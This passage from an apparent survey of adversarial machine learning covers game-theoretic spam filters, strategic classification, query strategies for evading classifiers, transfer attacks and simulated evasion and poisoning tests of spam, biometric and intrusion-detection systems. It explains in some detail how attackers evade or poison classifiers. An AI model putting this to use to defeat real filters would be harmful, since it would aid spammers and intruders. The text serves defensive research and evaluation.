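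In their model, the learner chooses the weights w of a linear classifier, and a single "sender", who represents all spammers and legitimate senders together, moves each training email from x to x′. Let s be the score w·x′ of the moved email, and let y be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. In the simplest version, the two sides minimise these costs:

learner: average of ln(1 + e^(−ys)) + (ρ_L / 2) × ‖w‖²

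sender: average of ln(1 + e^s) + (ρ_S / 2) × average of ‖x′ − x‖²

The learner is trained to produce scores that match the labels while keeping its weights small. The sender wants all mail to score low, without having to change the emails much. These aims conflict on spam but agree on legitimate mail.

At least one equilibrium exists if both loss functions are smooth and convex, the penalty terms are strongly convex, and each side chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set. For the equilibrium to be unique, the two loss functions must also have the same curvature at every score, and the penalties must be strong enough. In the version above, the condition on the penalties is

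ρ_L × ρ_S ≥ 1

If changing emails carries only a small penalty, with ρ_S = 0.1, the learner needs ρ_L to be at least 10. Strong penalties make each side's costs rise steeply as it moves away from its best choice, which outweighs the effect of the other side's moves. This version also meets a technical condition on costs that differ between emails.

Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, stated conditions for a unique equilibrium, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof, and the 2012 theorem replaces their result. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When the researchers violated the bound by a factor of up to four, repeated runs still reached the same equilibrium. At factors of eight and sixteen, some runs did not converge or moved toward different equilibria.

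The set must be convex, which excludes features that can only be 0 or 1, such as whether a word is present. Brückner and colleagues therefore let the sender move emails through a continuous space, where a point need not correspond to any email someone could write. They expected this to make the filter more cautious than necessary, though less cautious than a worst-case filter.

They tested the method on four email collections, training on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages at a time. The table compares the F-measures of ordinary logistic regression and the equilibrium version. The F-measure combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked mail that is spam, and a perfect filter scores 1.

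| Collection | No reaction: ordinary | No reaction: equilibrium | Sender plays equilibrium: ordinary | Sender plays equilibrium: equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The equilibrium filter was a little worse when nobody reacted and a little better against the sender it was built for.

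A test on real mail is more informative, because nobody knows whether spammers play an equilibrium. Brückner and colleagues trained filters on old mail and tested them on 20 successive batches of later mail from each collection. The equilibrium version of the support vector machine was significantly better than the ordinary version in 65 comparisons and significantly worse in 2. It also beat a worst-case method that assumed spammers would delete up to 25 words per message, winning 57 comparisons and losing 3.

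The advantage almost disappeared on the TREC 2007 collection, which covers only a few months, so the method seems to help most when mail has had time to change. Some of that change was probably ordinary drift, which the experiment cannot separate from spammers' reactions. The advantage also shrank with more training data, and training took up to 150 times as long. The researchers had little basis for estimating ρ_S, the sender's penalty for making changes, even from recent mail, so they used fixed values.

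### A game with a known solution

In hypothesis testing, the defender may have an optimal strategy that does not depend on the attacker's costs. *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (Barni and Tondi, 2013) took a first step towards the general theory that Barni had called for the year before. In its game, the defender receives a sequence of n symbols and must decide whether it came from a genuine source X, such as a particular camera. The attacker takes a sequence from another source Y and alters it so that the defender will accept it, with a limit on the average change per symbol.

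They started from an earlier result for the case in which both sides know the distribution P_X of the genuine source. The defender looks only at how often each symbol occurs, and the probability of a false alarm must be at most 2^(−λn), where λ is a number fixed in advance. The solution follows in four steps:

1. The probability that the genuine source produces symbol frequencies P is roughly 2^(−n × KL(P‖P_X)). The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how far P is from P_X.
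2. The defender therefore has to accept all frequencies whose divergence from P_X is below λ, and may reject the rest.
3. Rejecting everything that the limit on false alarms allows is the best choice whatever the attacker does. Game theorists call such a strategy dominant.
4. The attacker can predict this choice, and the best reply is to bring the frequencies as close to P_X as the limit on changes allows.

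No cycle arises, because only one side has to react to the other. The defender does not even need to know P_Y.

Suppose the genuine source produces 0s and 1s equally often and λ is 0.1. The defender accepts long sequences with between 31.6% and 68.4% ones. An attacker whose source produces 80% ones has to flip about 12% of the symbols for the defender to accept the sequence. If λ is 0.01, which allows more false alarms, the defender accepts only sequences with between 44.1% and 55.9% ones, and the attacker has to flip about 24%.

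Barni and Tondi call the set of sources that the attacker can disguise in this way the indistinguishability region. If Y is outside the region, the defender's probability of accepting a disguised sequence falls exponentially as sequences get longer, but no permitted test achieves this if Y is inside.

Their 2013 paper replaces P_X with training sequences from the genuine source. The defender compares the symbol frequencies in the test and training sequences, and still has a dominant strategy when the sequences are long. The attacker does better than when both sides know P_X exactly. The indistinguishability region is the same whether the two sides have the same training sequence or independent ones.

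The restriction to symbol frequencies is a limitation because an attacker's changes may leave patterns in the order of the symbols, which the defender ignores. Barni and Tondi adopted it because they considered the unrestricted game too hard to solve. Their results also concern very long sequences from a source without memory, whereas a spam filter must judge a single short message whose words depend on one another.

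### Putting probabilities on the attacker's choices

The spam games need much more information. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows all the other's costs and gains. They conceded that such knowledge was unlikely in practice, but thought each side could usually make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, soon called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. The designer does not know the spammer's costs either. Brückner and colleagues later assumed that both sides know both cost functions.

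Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, replaced the guess with a probability distribution. Their approach, adversarial risk analysis, advises only the defender and treats the attacker's decision as random:

1. The designer chooses distributions for the value of a delivered spam message, the cost of changing it, the spammer's appetite for risk, and the spammer's estimate of the chance of being caught.
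2. A program draws one value from each distribution and works out the best attack for a spammer with those values.
3. It repeats this many times. The share of draws in which the spammer turns x into x′ is an estimate of the probability P(x → x′).
4. The filter computes p_A(x′ | M) as the sum of P(x → x′) × p(x | M) over all possible originals x, and applies Bayes' formula.

If the designer knew the spammer's costs and beliefs exactly, every P(x → x′) would be 0 or 1, as in the filter by Dalvi and colleagues.

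Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on 4,601 emails described by 54 words, with a spammer who could add one word to each message. Their filter classified more than 90% of the attacked mail correctly, and did better on it than naive Bayes did on unaltered mail. Its accuracy fell as the designer's uncertainty about the spammer grew. However, they set the simulated spammer's values to the averages of the designer's distributions, so the designer's beliefs about the spammer were correct on average.

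The distributions are hard to choose, especially the one for the spammer's estimate of the chance of being caught. That estimate depends on what the spammer thinks the filter expects spammers to do, which depends on what the spammer thinks the designer believes about spammers. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping this regress at the level where no more information is available, and using a distribution at that level that assumes as little as possible.

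The method also takes a lot of computation. If a received email contains 20 of the 54 words and the spammer may have added one, there are 21 possible originals. A straightforward program that makes 1,000 draws for each original, as in the experiment, solves 21,000 small attack problems to classify a single email. If the spammer may have added up to two words, there are 211 possible originals.

*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks: A Bayesian Approach* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to more than two classes and to classifiers that do not model p(x | y). The program generates an input, simulates an attack on it, and keeps the original only if the result matches what the classifier received. Exact matches are very rare when there are many features, so the program accepts near matches, judged by summary statistics that someone must choose for each problem. For large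 neural networks, Gallego and colleagues instead simulate attacks during training, which makes later decisions faster.

An experiment with a classifier that sorts programs into harmless software and three types of malware showed why a defence is needed. The classifier was right 69% of the time on unaltered programs, but only 53% of the time when an attacker could change one of 76 features, and 42% when the attacker could change four.

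Adversarial risk analysis returns to the Bayes rule and builds the designer's beliefs about the attacker into the distribution. It can use partial knowledge that a perturbation set ignores, for example that most spammers avoid expensive changes. But the filter is optimal only if those beliefs are right, whereas a bound on robust risk holds for every attacker who stays within the perturbation set, whatever their goals.

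### People who want a favourable decision

Many people change their data without wanting the classifier to fail. For example, a university applicant may retake an exam or hire a tutor to meet an admission rule, and wants to be admitted whether or not that is the right decision. Research on this behaviour is called strategic classification. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the 2012 paper on prediction games and to 2016 work by Moritz Hardt and colleagues.

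In the basic model, a person with features x can move to any point in a set N(x), which contains the points worth the cost of reaching. Given a published rule h, the person is accepted if and only if N(x) contains a point that h accepts.

The direction of movement makes this very different from evasion. Suppose unqualified applicants' scores follow N(−2, 1), qualified applicants' scores follow N(+2, 1), and everyone can raise their score by up to 1. If the university raises its threshold from 0 to 1, the same people get in as when nobody could change their score, and the error stays at 2.3%. An attacker who could move every score by 1 in the harmful direction would cause an error of at least 15.9%. However, the higher threshold means that 13.6% of the qualified applicants now have to make an effort to get in.

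Learning such a rule from examples can be harder than learning one that resists evasion. The difficulty depends on the VC dimension of the induced class, which contains each rule as it works after people have moved. Filmus and colleagues constructed a class of rules on a line that has VC dimension 1 but whose induced class has infinite VC dimension, no matter how short a distance people can move.

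In a simplified version, each set S of whole numbers from 1 to n has a rule that accepts one point slightly above each number in S and nothing else. The decimal digits of the offset encode S, so no two rules accept the same point. People start at 1⅓, 2⅓ and so on, and can move by up to ⅓. The person at i + ⅓ can reach an accepted point if and only if i is in S, so the induced rules can produce every pattern of acceptances.

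The coding idea is the same as in the spam filters with loopholes, which defeat every proper learner under evasion. An improper learner can still succeed in that setting by taking a vote, but no learner can succeed here. With 1,000 equally common positions and a training sample of 100 people, the learner has no information about at least 900 positions, so its expected error is at least 45% when S is chosen at random.

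Filmus and colleagues proved that the induced class is still learnable if both the rules and the sets N(x) can be written as formulas that use arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms and have a fixed number of adjustable parameters. This covers linear and polynomial rules, decision trees and common measures of distance, but excludes sets N(x) that depend on endlessly oscillating functions. The general theorem does not specify a constant in the sample size. If the formulas use only polynomials, the VC dimension of the induced class is at most proportional to k² × l × log D, where k is the number of parameters, l the number of features and D the complexity of the formulas.

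*Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) shows that strategic behaviour can also lower the VC dimension, but not if the original class has finite VC dimension and is closed under rescaling of the inputs. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) shows that no algorithm can learn a non-trivial class for every possible set of moves, because if everyone can imitate everyone else, a rule accepts either everyone or no one.

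The theory changes again when people really improve, because the correct label can change along with the features. An applicant who studies harder, for example, may become qualified. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) describes a class that can be learned when people only game the rule, but for which no algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/16 when they truly improve. In another example, improvement makes learning easier, but every learner has an error of at least 1/2 when people game the rule. A university that cannot tell tutoring for the test from real learning therefore does not know which theory applies.

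## How many queries an attacker needs to evade a classifier

In the game that Dalvi and colleagues analysed, the spammer knows every weight of the filter. Real spammers usually start without that knowledge, but they can open an account with the email provider, send themselves test messages and see which ones arrive. Each test message is a query. The number of queries a spammer needs to evade the filter measures how much protection the provider gains by keeping the weights secret.

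### Finding a cheap disguise

In 2005, Lowd and Meek turned this search into a learning problem. The attacker has an ideal input x^A, such as the most persuasive version of an advertisement, which the classifier blocks. The attacker also has one input that the classifier accepts, and can ask about any other. Changing feature i by one unit costs a_i, so an altered input x costs

a(x) = sum over all features of a_i × |x_i − x_i^A|

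The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, is the lowest cost of any input the classifier accepts. The attacker must find an accepted input that costs at most k times the MAC, using a number of queries polynomial in the size of the problem. Unlike PAC learning, which requires a classifier that is right on most inputs from some distribution, this task involves no distribution and requires only one such input.

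An example with two features shows why linear classifiers are easy to evade. Suppose a filter blocks messages for which 2x₁ + x₂ exceeds 4. The spammer's ideal message is (4, 2), which scores 10, so the spammer has to lower the score by 6. If changing either feature has a cost of 1 per unit, the total cost is 3 for changing only x₁, 6 for changing only x₂, and somewhere in between for changing both. All inputs with the same cost form a diamond around the ideal message. As the diamond grows, one of its corners reaches the straight boundary first, and at a corner only one feature differs from the ideal. The lowest-cost evasion therefore changes only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost.

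The spammer can find that feature by experiment. From a point close to the boundary, x₂ has to move twice as far as x₁ to change the answer, so the weight of x₂ is half that of x₁. Lowd and Meek proved that for continuous features, such measurements can bring the attacker within any chosen factor 1 + ε of the MAC.

Boolean features, such as whether a word is present, don't allow small steps towards the boundary. Even deciding whether a given feature can change the filter's decision is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. But if all changes cost the same, the attacker can get within a factor of two of the MAC. The method starts from an accepted message and repeatedly undoes one of its differences from the ideal message, or replaces two differences with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. If another accepted message had fewer than half as many differences,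 its most helpful change would do more than the current message's two least helpful changes combined, so the method would not have stopped yet.

Lowd and Meek tested this on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Against a naive Bayes filter, a simulated spammer with a list of 23,000 words typically needed 261,000 queries to disguise one message, and 6.5 million in the worst case. With a list of 1,000 random words and a different linear filter, the spammer typically needed 9,000. The disguises never changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against naive Bayes, and 28% against the other filter, in which the spammer found no word that changed the filter's classification. Although 261,000 queries is a lot for one message, Lowd and Meek expected knowledge of spam to reduce the number considerably.

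### Classifiers with one convex region

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to classifiers whose blocked or accepted region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Linear classifiers qualify, and so does an anomaly detector that accepts everything inside a sphere.

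If the blocked region is convex, it contains a whole diamond whenever it contains the corners. With D features there are 2D corners, so 2D queries show whether the MAC is above or below a given cost. The attacker then narrows the range by repeated halving. If C⁻ and C⁺ are the initial upper and lower limits on the MAC, the number of halvings is

L = log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) ), rounded up

For a thousandfold initial range and an accuracy of 1%, L is 10. With 1,000 features, the attacker needs at most 20,000 queries, or about 16,000 if the search visits the corners in a better order. No method can guarantee success with fewer than 1,000 queries.

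A convex accepted region is harder to find, because the growing diamond may first touch it between two corners. For this case Nelson and colleagues used a randomised method that samples points from the accepted region and repeatedly cuts away a part too far from the diamond's centre. The number of queries grows as D⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors. This counts as efficient in theory, but for 1,000 features it means about 10¹⁵ queries, which is too many for a spammer to make.

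Reconstructing the boundary of a general convex region can take exponentially many queries. Evasion avoids most of this work because the attacker doesn't need to know the exact boundary. After the attacker has tested the corners, many boundaries still fit the classifier's answers, but the attacker only needs one input that would be accepted, and nearly optimal for the attacker, under all of them.

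The result also depends on how the attacker measures cost. If cost is straight-line distance, the diamond becomes a ball, and no small set of points shows whether the blocked region contains it. A cheaper accepted input could always lie between the directions already tested. The number of queries needed in the worst case is then at least

( (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) )^((D − 2)/2)

With 100 features, this is about 1.3 million queries to find an input within twice the MAC, and 2 × 10³⁷ to find one within 10% of it. An attacker who can accept ten times the MAC needs to test only the 200 directions toward the diamond's corners. A similar exponential bound holds when cost is the largest change to any feature, the usual measure for images. These bounds describe the worst case over all convex blocked regions, so a particular trained classifier may be much easier to evade.

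The upper bounds have limits too. They assume that the attacker can query any list of feature values, whereas a spammer has to write an email with those values. The queries also surround the ideal input, so a provider who notices the pattern could work out what the attacker wants to send.

### Ten open problems

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, in *Classifier Evasion*, a position paper from the same year, listed ten open problems.

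| | Question | What researchers knew in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do the upper and lower bounds for convex regions match, and is there an efficient method without randomness? | For a convex blocked region, L + √L × D queries are enough and L + D are necessary, up to constants |
| 2 | Is evasion efficient for any larger family? | Only for linear classifiers with Boolean features, within a factor of two |
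| 3 | Is it efficient for nonlinear support vector machines? | Finding a few decisive training examples might be enough |
| 4 | What makes a non-convex region hard to evade? | Many separate low-cost spots can mislead a local search |
| 5 | When is reconstruction as easy as evasion? | For linear classifiers, but not for convex regions in general |
| 6 | What does a substitute classifier, trained on similar data, reveal? | Its MAC might provide a starting estimate |
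| 7 | How much does feedback beyond the label help? | D + 1 scores reveal a linear classifier completely |
| 8 | Are randomised classifiers harder to evade? | Each answer reveals less, but nobody had proved that more queries are necessary |
| 9 | How can an attacker build real objects with the desired features? | Some lists of features match no real object |
| 10 | Can an attacker mislead a classifier that retrains on the queries, and evade it too? | Labelling every query malicious causes false positives |

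Later papers partly answer questions 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8. On questions 2 and 4, the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that uses only the classifier's labels. It approaches the smallest possible perturbation, measured by straight-line distance, if the boundary has limited curvature, even if the boundary doesn't enclose a convex region. On question 8, Głuch and Urbanke proved that a randomised add-on can raise the number of queries needed. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports a less encouraging analysis, in which the defender's best policy tended to be to randomise uniformly or not at all. Kloft and Laskov partly answer question 10 for one simple detector, with a limit on how far an attacker can shift it as it retrains.

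### Labels, scores and gradients

The gradient of a classifier's score gives, for each feature, the rate at which the score changes with that feature. Anyone who knows the classifier can calculate the whole gradient at once. An attacker who sees only scores can estimate it by changing one feature at a time, which takes D + 1 queries for D features. One estimate is enough for a linear classifier, because its gradient is the same everywhere. A neural network's gradient differs from point to point, so the attacker has to estimate it again after each step. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so each step would take 3,073 queries.

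The gradient attack of 2013 and the work of Szegedy and colleagues dealt with a different problem from Lowd and Meek's. The query algorithms guarantee evasion with a near-minimal change to the input, but they need a straight or convex boundary. Following a gradient requires only a score that changes smoothly, so it also works on neural networks. But the gradient only describes how the score changes near the current point, so following it can lead to a point where no small step helps, even though a different, smaller change to the original input would evade the classifier.

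Attackers who see only labels learn most from inputs near the decision boundary, where a small change can alter the label. According to *Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword* (2021), they mainly need to know the direction perpendicular to the boundary there. The paper argues that training a network to resist gradient attacks can help them by making the boundary flatter.

Experiments show that gradients help attackers but aren't necessary. *BlackboxBench* (2023) reports that for the same image, an attack that uses gradients can succeed where one that uses scores fails or needs many more queries. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced an attack that uses only the classifier's output labels. It starts with a large change to the image and gradually reduces it. On standard image tasks, the final changes were about as small as those made by gradient attacks.

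*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), a study of attacks on language models, gives a general rule that the minimum number of queries is inversely proportional to the information each answer reveals about what the attacker wants to know. Identifying one of a million equally likely possibilities takes about 20 bits of information, so an attacker needs at least 20 queries if the answers are yes or no, but might need only two if each answer is a score that reveals ten bits. This fits the assessment in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) that attacks using scores are generally stronger than attacks using labels.

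Counting queries can also be misleading if some carry a higher penalty for the attacker than others. For example, a blocked message, unlike a delivered one, may draw attention to the sender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) therefore minimises the attacker's total penalty instead of the number of queries. If the penalty for a blocked query is ten times that for a delivered one, a binary search that divides the range unevenly has an expected total penalty about 30% lower than one that halves it.

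### Why attacks transfer

Inputs that fool one classifier often fool others, so an attacker can search for them on a substitute and then try them on the target. The substitute doesn't have to be a close copy. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 10,000 features and weights of +1 or −1, small shifts in the right directions moved the score by 1,000. If a substitute has the correct sign for only 60% of the weights, shifts of the same size still move the score by 200, because small advantages on many features add up. Shifts in random directions move it by about 10.

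Classifiers trained for the same task also tend to rely on the same features. In the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, one fixed shift of the weak features works against every highly accurate classifier. The attacker needs to know how the data are distributed but doesn't need to query the target.

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, proved conditions under which transfer must eventually succeed. Their method trains a substitute on the target's answers and looks for an input that fools the substitute. If the target classifies that input correctly, the method adds it to the substitute's training data and searches a smaller area around it. The area shrinks by a factor t each round. Let δ be its initial radius, γ a limit on how fast the substitute's output can change, and m the margin by which the substitute fits its training data. An input must transfer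 by round n at the latest, once

δ × γ × tⁿ ≤ m

With δ = 0.125 and t = 0.99 from their experiments, and assuming γ = 10 and m = 0.1, that is 252 rounds.

The proof relies heavily on the assumption that the attacker can fool the substitute in every round. If the target makes no errors in the search area, this assumption must eventually fail, because there is no evading input to find. The theorem therefore only partly answers question 6, and doesn't show that every classifier is vulnerable.

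In experiments on 100 large photographs, the method always fooled a standard network, using an average of 488 queries when it had access only to labels. That is far fewer than the number of features, about 150,000, but the changes to the photographs were not close to the smallest that would have worked. The largest change to any pixel averaged 0.153 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 30 times the usual attack size for similar photographs in Yang and colleagues' comparison. When the method had access to scores, this average fell only to 0.122.

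### What secrecy is worth

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) asked how many queries an attacker needs if it knows everything except the training examples and any random choices made during training. The attacker has unlimited computing power and must do at least half as much damage as one who knows the classifier completely.

Their lower bound follows from counting. An attacker who receives q yes-or-no answers can get at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and so can choose among at most 2^q plans for altering inputs. If any one plan works against at most a share s of the classifiers that training might have produced, the attacker's chance of success is at most 2^q × s. For a 99% chance, q must be at least log₂(0.99/s), which is 20 queries if s is one in a million.

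The number of queries therefore depends on the learning algorithm. In one of their examples, the two classes lie on parallel line segments. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example has a boundary with many independent irregularities, so the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the amount of training data. A linear classifier's boundary is a single line, which the attacker can locate by finding two points on it. But a high query count doesn't make a classifier robust. On the same task, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the classes has no errors for the attacker to find, so it is the better choice even though its boundary is easy to locate.

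Głuch and Urbanke also proved that for many learning algorithms, an attacker needs more queries to evade a more accurate classifier, but the guaranteed minimum grows slowly with accuracy. Suppose a classifier errs on one ordinary input in a million, its errors are spread as evenly as possible, and a fully informed attacker could fool it on half of all inputs. The theorem then guarantees only that an attacker who relies on queries needs at least 18 of them.

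Secrecy can still help in practice. A spammer who needs 261,000 test messages may give up or attract attention, and a provider can limit the number of messages per account. But spammers can open more accounts, and query limits do little against inputs that transfer from a substitute model. Hiding the classifier's scores doesn't remove the weakness either. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) assumes an attacker who sees only the top label from an online service, and *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) argues that such attacks expose systems that rely on obscurity.

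Training data may be hard to keep secret. Barreno and colleagues pointed out that an attacker might record all network traffic while a detector is collecting its training data. If the attacker also knows the learning algorithm, and the algorithm makes no random choices, the attacker can train an identical detector and needs no queries.

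## Estimating security by simulating attacks

A designer who cannot rely on secrecy needs to know how a classifier will perform against an attacker who knows a good deal about it. Cross-validation cannot measure this, because it tests only on the kind of data the designer has collected. Adding past attacks to that data helps only a little. Spammers, for example, adapt their disguises to the filter they face, so the messages a designer should use to test a new filter have not been written when the filter is being designed.

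In 2014, Biggio and colleagues proposed that designers produce these messages themselves, in what they call a what-if analysis. The designer assumes a particular attacker, works out what that attacker would do to the data, and measures the classifier's performance on the result. Simulation should slow the arms race between designers and attackers without ending it, because attackers need more time and skill to find a weakness the designer has not already fixed.

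### Building attacked data sets

The designer starts by describing the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. From these follows a strategy, which determines how frequent each class becomes, what share of each class the attacker manipulates, and how the features of the manipulated examples change. Biggio and colleagues express this in a model with an extra variable A, which is T (true) for manipulated examples and F (false) for all others:

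p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A | Y) p(X | Y, A)

The training data and the data in use each have their own version of the three factors. The features of malicious examples then follow a mixture:

p(X | M) = p(X | M, A = T) p(A = T | M) + p(X | M, A = F) p(A = F | M)

The designer still makes a weaker form of the stationarity assumption, that examples nobody has manipulated follow the distribution of the collected data, and therefore has to model only what the attacker changes. In the one-dimensional spam filter with threshold 0, suppose spammers lower the score of 60% of their messages by 1. The filter then misses 15.9% of the disguised messages and 2.3% of the others, or 0.6 × 15.9% + 0.4 × 2.3% = 10.4% of all spam.

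For real email, nobody has a formula for the features of disguised spam. The algorithm in the 2014 paper gets around this by drawing from pools of examples. It takes an ordinary training set or test set, such as one from cross-validation, and builds an attacked version of it:

1. Choose a class y at random according to p(Y).
2. Decide at random, according to p(A | y), whether the example is manipulated.
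3. Draw the features from p(X | y, a) if there is a formula for it. Otherwise pick an example, with replacement, from the pool for that class and that value of A.
4. Add the example to the new set, and repeat until the set is large enough.

The unmanipulated pools come from the collected data. The manipulated pools can come from any program that simulates the attack, including those that researchers had already written for single applications. The designer then trains the classifier on the new training set, tests it on the new test set, and averages the results over several pairs of sets.

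Some poisoning attacks require a small change to the procedure, because the best example to plant depends on those already in the training data. For these attacks, the program first draws all the classes and values of A, then fills in the unmanipulated examples, and finally creates the attack examples one at a time.

Biggio and colleagues expected their estimates to have about the same bias and variance as ordinary cross-validation. That is reassuring about sampling error, but resampling cannot show whether real spammers will behave like the simulated ones.

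### Three experiments

The paper applies the procedure to three systems. In each case the attacker manipulates only malicious examples.

| | Spam filter | Face and fingerprint system | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of attack | Evasion | Evasion | Poisoning |
| Malicious share of the training data | As collected | As collected | Raised from 0 to 50% |
| Manipulated malicious examples in training | None | None | All |
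| Manipulated malicious examples in testing | All | All | None |
| Change to the features | Up to n_max words per message | One matching score replaced by a real user's | Planted packets have the same features as later intrusions |

In the spam experiment, a designer must choose between two kinds of linear classifier, a support vector machine and logistic regression, and between vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. The eight resulting filters were trained on 10,000 emails from a public collection and tested on the next 10,000. Performance is the area under the curve that plots the fraction of spam caught against the fraction of legitimate mail blocked, up to the point where the filter blocks 10% of legitimate mail. Scores range from 0, for a filter that catches no spam within that limit, to 0.1, for a perfect filter.

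Without an attack, the eight filters performed so similarly that a designer could have picked any of them. Biggio and colleagues then let the simulated spammer make the most damaging word changes in every message. Every filter's score fell to zero after 30 to 50 changes, but some fell much faster than others. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every number of changes, so a designer who ran this test would have had a clear reason to choose it.

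Two five-word filters show how such a difference can stay hidden. The first, from the earlier example, has weights of 1.5 for "cheap", 1.2 for "pills", 0.8 for "click", −2 for "meeting" and −1 for "agenda". The second gives each spam word a weight of 1.2 and each innocent word −1.2. Both block any message that scores above 1. The test set contains ten spam messages: four with all three spam words, four with "cheap" and "pills", and two with only "cheap". As before, the spammer goes through the words in decreasing order of absolute weight and changes those that help.

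| Word changes allowed | Spam caught with uneven weights | Spam caught with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The filter with uneven weights depends heavily on "meeting", so a spammer can lower its score by 2 by inserting that one word. With equal weights, no single change lowers the score by more than 1.2. Cross-validation produces only the top row of the table, where the filters are tied.

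The second system accepts or rejects people by comparing their face and fingerprint with stored templates. Many designers believed such a system is safer than one that checks a single trait, because an impostor would have to fake both. Biggio and colleagues tested this with matching scores from 517 people. They simulated a perfect fake by replacing one of an impostor's two scores with the score of the person the impostor claimed to be. At a setting that accepts 90% of real users, the system accepts 0.1% of impostors who use no fake, 10% of those who fake the face, and about 70% of those who fake the fingerprint.

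The reason is that the system multiplies the evidence from the two traits, so strong evidence from one can outweigh contrary evidence from the other. Suppose a matching fingerprint is 10,000 times as likely to come from the real user as from an impostor, while a poor face match is 50 times as likely to come from an impostor. Together they still favour the real user by 200 to 1. This calculation is correct for the impostors in the training data, none of whom had faked either trait.

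The third system learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm for anything unusual. The designer has to choose a parameter γ, which determines how far each training packet's influence extends. At distance d from the packet, its influence is e^(−γd²), so at a distance of 3 it is 0.01 for γ = 0.5 and 0.91 for γ = 0.01.

On clean data, γ = 0.5 did slightly better than γ = 0.01. The simulated attacker then planted harmless packets in the training data with the same features as the intrusions in the test set. With about 1% of planted packets, or some 200 alongside 20,000 genuine ones, γ = 0.5 already did worse. With γ = 0.01, performance barely changed until planted packets made up more than 30% of the training data. At γ = 0.5, the detector can form a separate peak around each planted packet, and it then accepts intrusions that fall under these peaks. At γ = 0.01, the many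 genuine packets nearby outweigh the planted ones.

In the spam and intrusion experiments, the simulation changed the designer's choice with little or no loss of ordinary performance, which is the best evidence for the method. The numbers are less reliable because they depend on the data sets and on assumptions such as perfect fakes, as Biggio and colleagues acknowledged.

### Testing on later data

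The spam filters in these experiments classified mail that arrived after their training data, and the intrusion detector learned from one day's traffic and classified the next day's. Ordinary cross-validation mixes data from different dates, which can make a classifier look better than it is. Suppose a spam campaign consists of 50 nearly identical messages. In tenfold cross-validation on shuffled mail, the filter that classifies each message has already trained on about 44 of the others. In actual use, the filter has to classify the campaign's first message without having trained on any of them.

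In 2019 Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues published TESSERACT, a set of rules for testing malware detectors without this error. All training programs must be older than all test programs. In each test period, the harmless and malicious programs must date from the same time, since a detector could otherwise succeed by telling old programs from new ones. The test data must contain a realistic share of malware. If a detector catches 95% of malware and raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless programs, 99% of its alarms are correct when half of the test programs are malicious, but only 91% when a tenth of them are. TESSERACT reports performance for each period and summarises it by the area under the resulting curve, so a detector that starts well but deteriorates quickly gets a low score.

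A test on later data includes some attacks, but they were aimed at the systems in use at the time, not at the classifier under test. To cover both drift and attacks, Biggio and colleagues suggested letting the distribution of unmanipulated data change over time and applying the simulated attack to the data from each period.

Testing for drift and attacks separately can understate the danger. Suppose the scores of undisguised spam drift down by 0.5 over a year, while the one-dimensional filter keeps its threshold of 0. Drift alone raises the share of missed spam from 2.3% to 6.7%, and an attack that lowers every score by 1 raises it to 15.9% without drift. When both happen, the filter misses 30.9%, compared with the 20.3% expected from adding the two increases. The combined effect is larger because drift leaves more spam close enough to the threshold for the attack to push it below.

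### An upper bound on security

A simulated attack may miss the worst manipulation, which is a more serious weakness than its dependence on the data. Robust risk is the error under the worst manipulation in the perturbation set, but a simulation measures the error only under the manipulations the program finds. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true accuracy under attack, and a better attack may later lower that bound.

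Suppose the designer tests the two five-word filters against a simulated spammer who misspells spam words but never inserts innocent ones. With one change allowed, both filters still catch eight of the ten messages, and the designer concludes that they are equally secure. But a spammer who inserts "meeting" gets six messages past the filter with uneven weights.

In the 2014 spam experiment, the greedy method finds the most damaging set of word changes for any linear filter, so this gap does not arise. For the intrusion detector, Biggio and colleagues had only an intuitive argument that planting copies of the intrusions' features was the attacker's best choice, so another poisoning strategy might do more damage to the setting that seemed safe.

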